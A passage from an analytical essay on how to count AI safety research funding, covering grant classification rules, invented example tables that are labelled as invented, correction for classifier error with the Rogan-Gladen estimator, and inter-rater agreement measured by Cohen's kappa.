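| Narrow system; harm is severe only if spread-out harm counts | 2 | 10 |
| Narrow system; no severe harm | 48 | 65 |

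These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Robustness grants cover aircraft, power grids and proofs about small networks. A typical fairness award funds research on a hiring tool or a credit formula. The two fairness awards in the top row might fund tests of whether a language model refuses weapons requests less reliably in Zulu than in English, a form of unequal treatment that could lead fairly directly to severe harm.

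Applying each rule to the table, and multiplying by the 6% and 2% shares, gives:

| Rule | Robustness pass rate | Robustness, share of AI funds | Fairness pass rate | Fairness, share of AI funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic criterion | 100% | 6.0% | 100% | 2.0% |
| "And", judged by test system | 8% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.04% |
| "And", judged by target system | 20% | 1.2% | 3% | 0.06% |
| The same, and spread-out harm counts | 23% | 1.4% | 10% | 0.2% |
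| "Or", judged by target system | 50% | 3.0% | 25% | 0.5% |
| The same, and spread-out harm counts | 52% | 3.1% | 35% | 0.7% |

Counting target systems instead of test systems multiplies the robustness total by 2.5 but adds only one fairness award. Many robustness projects start on small systems, as the invented error-bounds award does, but fairness researchers have less reason to do so. Someone who wants to know whether a hiring program rejects too many women has to test that program, or a very similar one, on the people it will screen.

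The definition of severe harm has the opposite effect. Counting spread-out harm more than triples the fairness total under "and" but raises the robustness total by only 15%. The 10% pass rate for fairness in the middle case therefore depends on counting spread-out harm. Under California's single-incident rule, it should be nearer 3%.

According to Silva, most of the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish have no trigger for discriminatory harm, but NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. An analyst who took the definition of severe harm from NVIDIA's framework would therefore pass many more fairness awards than one who used a typical competitor's. Silva argues that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Setting a minimum loss per person and a minimum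 total loss, and applying both equally to every award, would partly answer that objection.

Some fairness research is also about safety measures. Silva mentions papers that found toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. An award for such work would fund the study of a safety tool inside a general-purpose system, but it would still be left out of the total unless the analyst counts spread-out harm. Leaving it out seems reasonable only if the total is meant to cover the prevention of catastrophe and not the side effects of safety work.

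Under "or", robustness keeps half of its topic total. Of the 50 awards that pass, 30 test or target general-purpose systems, and the other 20 concern aircraft, grids and other narrow systems that could kill many people. Fairness keeps a quarter of its topic total, all from awards that study general-purpose systems. The "or" total for fairness will probably keep rising as employers, banks and hospitals replace dedicated programs with language models, even if the research questions stay the same.

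### Why a rarer class is harder to count

The recount makes the class much smaller, and small classes are harder to count accurately. Two error rates matter here: recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, and specificity, the share of non-members that a reader or a program correctly leaves out. Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and an agency has made 2,000 AI awards:

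| | Class is 10% of awards | Class is 1% of awards |
|---|---|---|
| True members | 200 | 20 |
| Members flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Non-members flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Total flagged | 270 (13.5%) | 117 (5.9%) |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

The program is equally good in both columns, but the right-hand column has 1,980 non-members, and 5% of them is five times the number of true members.

This hides much of the effect of changing the criterion. The true total falls by 90% between the columns, but the program's total falls by only 57%. It would also hide most of a trend. If the true share doubled from 1% to 2%, the flagged share would rise only from 5.9% to 6.7%, and an official looking at the graph might conclude that little had changed.

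In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) face the same problem when they estimate what share of Pinterest's views goes to posts that break its rules. In their example, a violation accounts for 0.1% of views. If the program wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its detections are false. Missed cases distort the estimate less, because a program with 90% recall misses a tenth of the violations however rare they are. The group therefore adjusts its instructions to the language model mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping recall above a set level.

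Dobi and colleagues also suggest correcting the estimate once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. For a class that makes up 1% of awards, that means a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or a specificity of 99.9%. To show with reasonable confidence that a program's specificity is that high, someone would have to check about 3,000 non-members and find no errors.

### Correcting the count for known errors

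If the error rates are known, an analyst can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one. The flagged share consists of members correctly flagged and non-members wrongly flagged. With *p* for the flagged share, *π* for the true share, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity:

*p* = *Se* × *π* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

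*π* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For the rare class above, *p* is 0.0585, so the estimate is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, or 1%. For the common class it is 0.085 ÷ 0.85, or 10%. Both estimates are exact because the example uses the program's true error rates.

An analyst has to estimate those rates from awards that people have already classified, and a small error in the specificity estimate can greatly distort the result for a rare class. If the true specificity is 95% but the analyst estimates 94%, the corrected share for the rare class is slightly below zero.

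*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, shows how uncertain a corrected figure can be. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%. But the study that measured the test's specificity included only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, more than the figure itself.

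The same standard error formula applies to the rare class. If the analyst checks the program on 50 members and 200 non-members, the corrected estimate is 1% with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true share could be anything from zero to nearly 5%. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 200 non-members. Checking 2,000 of them would reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points, but the invented agency has only 1,980, and if someone read them all, the program would no longer be useful.

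The correction can also become unstable, because dividing by *Se* + *Sp* − 1 magnifies every error when that quantity is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With sensitivity of 60% instead of 90%, an error of one point in the flagged share becomes 1.8 points in the result instead of 1.2. The result is negative when the flagged share is below the false alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, sets such results to zero. For grants, a zero would more likely mean that the error rates were wrong than that the agency funds no safety research.

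Error rates measured on the awards someone checked also have to hold for the awards being counted. Edwards and colleagues think a lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity is perhaps the largest barrier to using the method. False alarms may become more common as more ordinary projects mention language models, so an analyst comparing 2021 with 2026 needs a separate check for each year.

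Another way to correct a total works directly in dollars. Suppose a program marks $40 million as safety funding. A person reads a random tenth of all the awards and finds that the program overstated their safety funding by $2.5 million. Scaling up by ten gives an overstatement of $25 million and a corrected total of $15 million. This method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it weights each award by its dollar value.

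In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) tested a more elaborate version on 121,070 short descriptions of grants from private foundations and charities to American universities, to determine whether each grant's stated purpose was research. Eight ways of combining the machine classifications gave totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After correction against a sample of 651 descriptions that people had read, the totals agreed to within $0.4 billion.

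Koomullil also found that, for a fixed number of human classifications, the total is more accurate when people classify descriptions that involve large sums and that the software is likely to get wrong. With 100 human classifications, this reduced the typical error in the total by 42% compared with choosing descriptions by dollar value alone. The approach can make the total less accurate if the software's stated confidence is unreliable.

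### How far readers agree

Corrections of this kind assume the human reading is correct. But in Koomullil's study, replacing one human reader with another moved the corrected total by as much as $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. After correction, disagreement between human readers was a bigger problem than software errors.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by chance:

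κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators each pass 10 awards out of 100, with five awards in common. They agree on those five and on the 85 that both reject, so observed agreement is 90%. If they had passed awards at random at the same rate, they would both say yes 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

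If each annotator had passed 50 awards and they still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Here passes are rare, and although the annotators also agree on 90% of awards overall, they agree on only five of the 15 that either of them passed. Percentage agreement alone therefore overstates reliability when most awards obviously fail.

Several teams have measured agreement on comparable tasks. *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research* covers grants on blood clots in veins, and *Semi-automated extraction of research topics and trends from NCI funding* (2023) covers radiology grants from the US National Cancer Institute. *After the Award* (2026) classifies ten programmes that give academics access to frontier AI.

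| Question | Who answered | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this grant about venous blood clots? | Two people | 0.95 | *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research* |
| Which of 60 topics does this radiology grant belong to? | Two people | 0.71 | *Semi-automated extraction of research topics and trends from NCI funding* |
| Is research the stated purpose of this grant? | Three people, in pairs | 0.51 to 0.64 | Koomullil |
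| Is it research, not research, or unclear? | Three people, in pairs | 0.34 to 0.48 | Koomullil |
| Is safety or ethics a main concern of this paper? | Two language models | 0.46 | Silva |
| How long does access to the AI last? | Two rounds of coding | 1.00 | *After the Award* |
| Who bears liability under the programme? | Two rounds of coding | 0.36 | *After the Award* |

Agreement is highest when the text answers the question directly and lowest when the question calls for interpretation. Which system the team tests is a factual question, like those about blood clots or the length of access, so agreement on the system condition is likely to be high. Whether there is a plausible path to severe harm calls for interpretation, like the question about liability, so agreement on the path condition is likely to be lower, perhaps 0.4 to 0.6. Nobody has measured either on grants.

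Silva's 0.46 also shows why one statistic isn't enough. The two models agreed on 85% of the papers, but 77% passed this test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such imbalance, gives 0.79. Publishing the four counts behind the statistic (both yes, both no, and the two kinds of disagreement) lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

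Readers whose agreement is moderate, as measured by kappa, can still produce very different totals. Koomullil's three readers classified 126, 136 and 180 of the 651 descriptions as research, so the most generous found 43% more than the strictest. One of them also reread 150 descriptions a few weeks later without seeing the earlier answers, and 25% of the classifications changed.

Discussing disagreements helps analysts classify awards more consistently. For *NIH Investment in HIV and Implementation Science*, analysts separately classified the same five awards, met to resolve their disagreements, and added detail to the written instructions. They did this three times before dividing up the rest, and then agreed on 78% to 100% of the awards, depending on the category. An analyst applying the six questions could do the same with 15 awards in about a day.

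Resolving disagreements between readers can also change a total. Koomullil's readers discussed the 152 descriptions on which they had split and classed 107 as research, including 46 of the 84 that only one reader had originally called research. The final total was $13.49 billion, compared with $11.29 billion from the first reader alone. A majority vote would have been quicker but would have given a noticeably lower total.

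### A score, a range or two columns

An analyst who doesn't trust a yes-or-no verdict could score each award instead. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) scored how thoroughly reports on AI models covered social impacts. On 390 items that two people scored, the scores matched exactly 85.4% of the time and were within one point 96.2% of the time. When awards are scored, a slightly stricter annotator shifts the total a little, whereas under a yes-or-no rule the same small difference can change the total by a whole award.

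Adding up scores can also make totals misleading. If 50 awards of $500,000 each score 0.1, they add $2.5 million to the total, as much as five awards of the same size that clearly pass. A funder could appear to spend that amount on preventing severe harm without making a single grant for that purpose.

A score for how central safety is to an award is also easy to confuse with a score for how sure the annotator is. Roytburg and Miller instructed the language model in their study to rate its confidence in each classification from 0.5 (uncertain) to 1.0 (very sure). Confidence scores can be added up to estimate how many awards pass, provided that about 70% of the awards scored 0.7 really do pass. Centrality scores can't be added up this way, because a half-relevant award is not the same as a 50% chance of a fully relevant one.

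A range is more honest than one number when the pass rates are this uncertain. The low and high cases above would give "between 0.2% and 3.7% of AI funds". But a minister can't put a range in a budget, and anyone arguing a case can quote whichever end suits them. Koomullil's earlier report on the same grants gave a spread of $11 billion to $15 billion, which the later paper calls honest but impossible for an office to act on. The true total can also lie outside the range if every reader makes the same mistake.

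The most informative option is to publish a topic and a system for every award and cross-tabulate them. Using the invented awards above, out of every $100 million of AI funding:

| | General-purpose system | Narrow system | Topic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | $1.8 million | $4.2 million | $6 million |
| Fairness | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |

Readers who want to classify by topic can use the last column, and those who care only about general-purpose AI can use the first. Neither group has to accept a view about harm. Real data would need another column for awards whose abstracts don't make clear which system is studied.

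There is some evidence that topic and purpose shouldn't share a label. *machine learning based classification research grant award records* describes an attempt to tag NSF awards automatically. The tags for scientific discipline described the research reasonably well, but the tags for social or economic objective had relatively poor precision. The path to harm is more like an objective than a discipline, so it belongs in its own column, where errors won't affect the other two columns.

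Silva's study made a similar separation. The language model recorded whether each abstract mentioned harm to people or social groups, independently of whether the paper was in the safety class. About 11% of the safety papers mentioned such harm, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. This separation let Silva check which findings were merely a result of the definitions.

For one sensitive question, the model also had to copy the relevant phrase from the abstract before choosing an answer. Annotators could do the same for the harm column, so that a reader who doubts an entry can see the phrase it was based on and change the entry without recoding the system.
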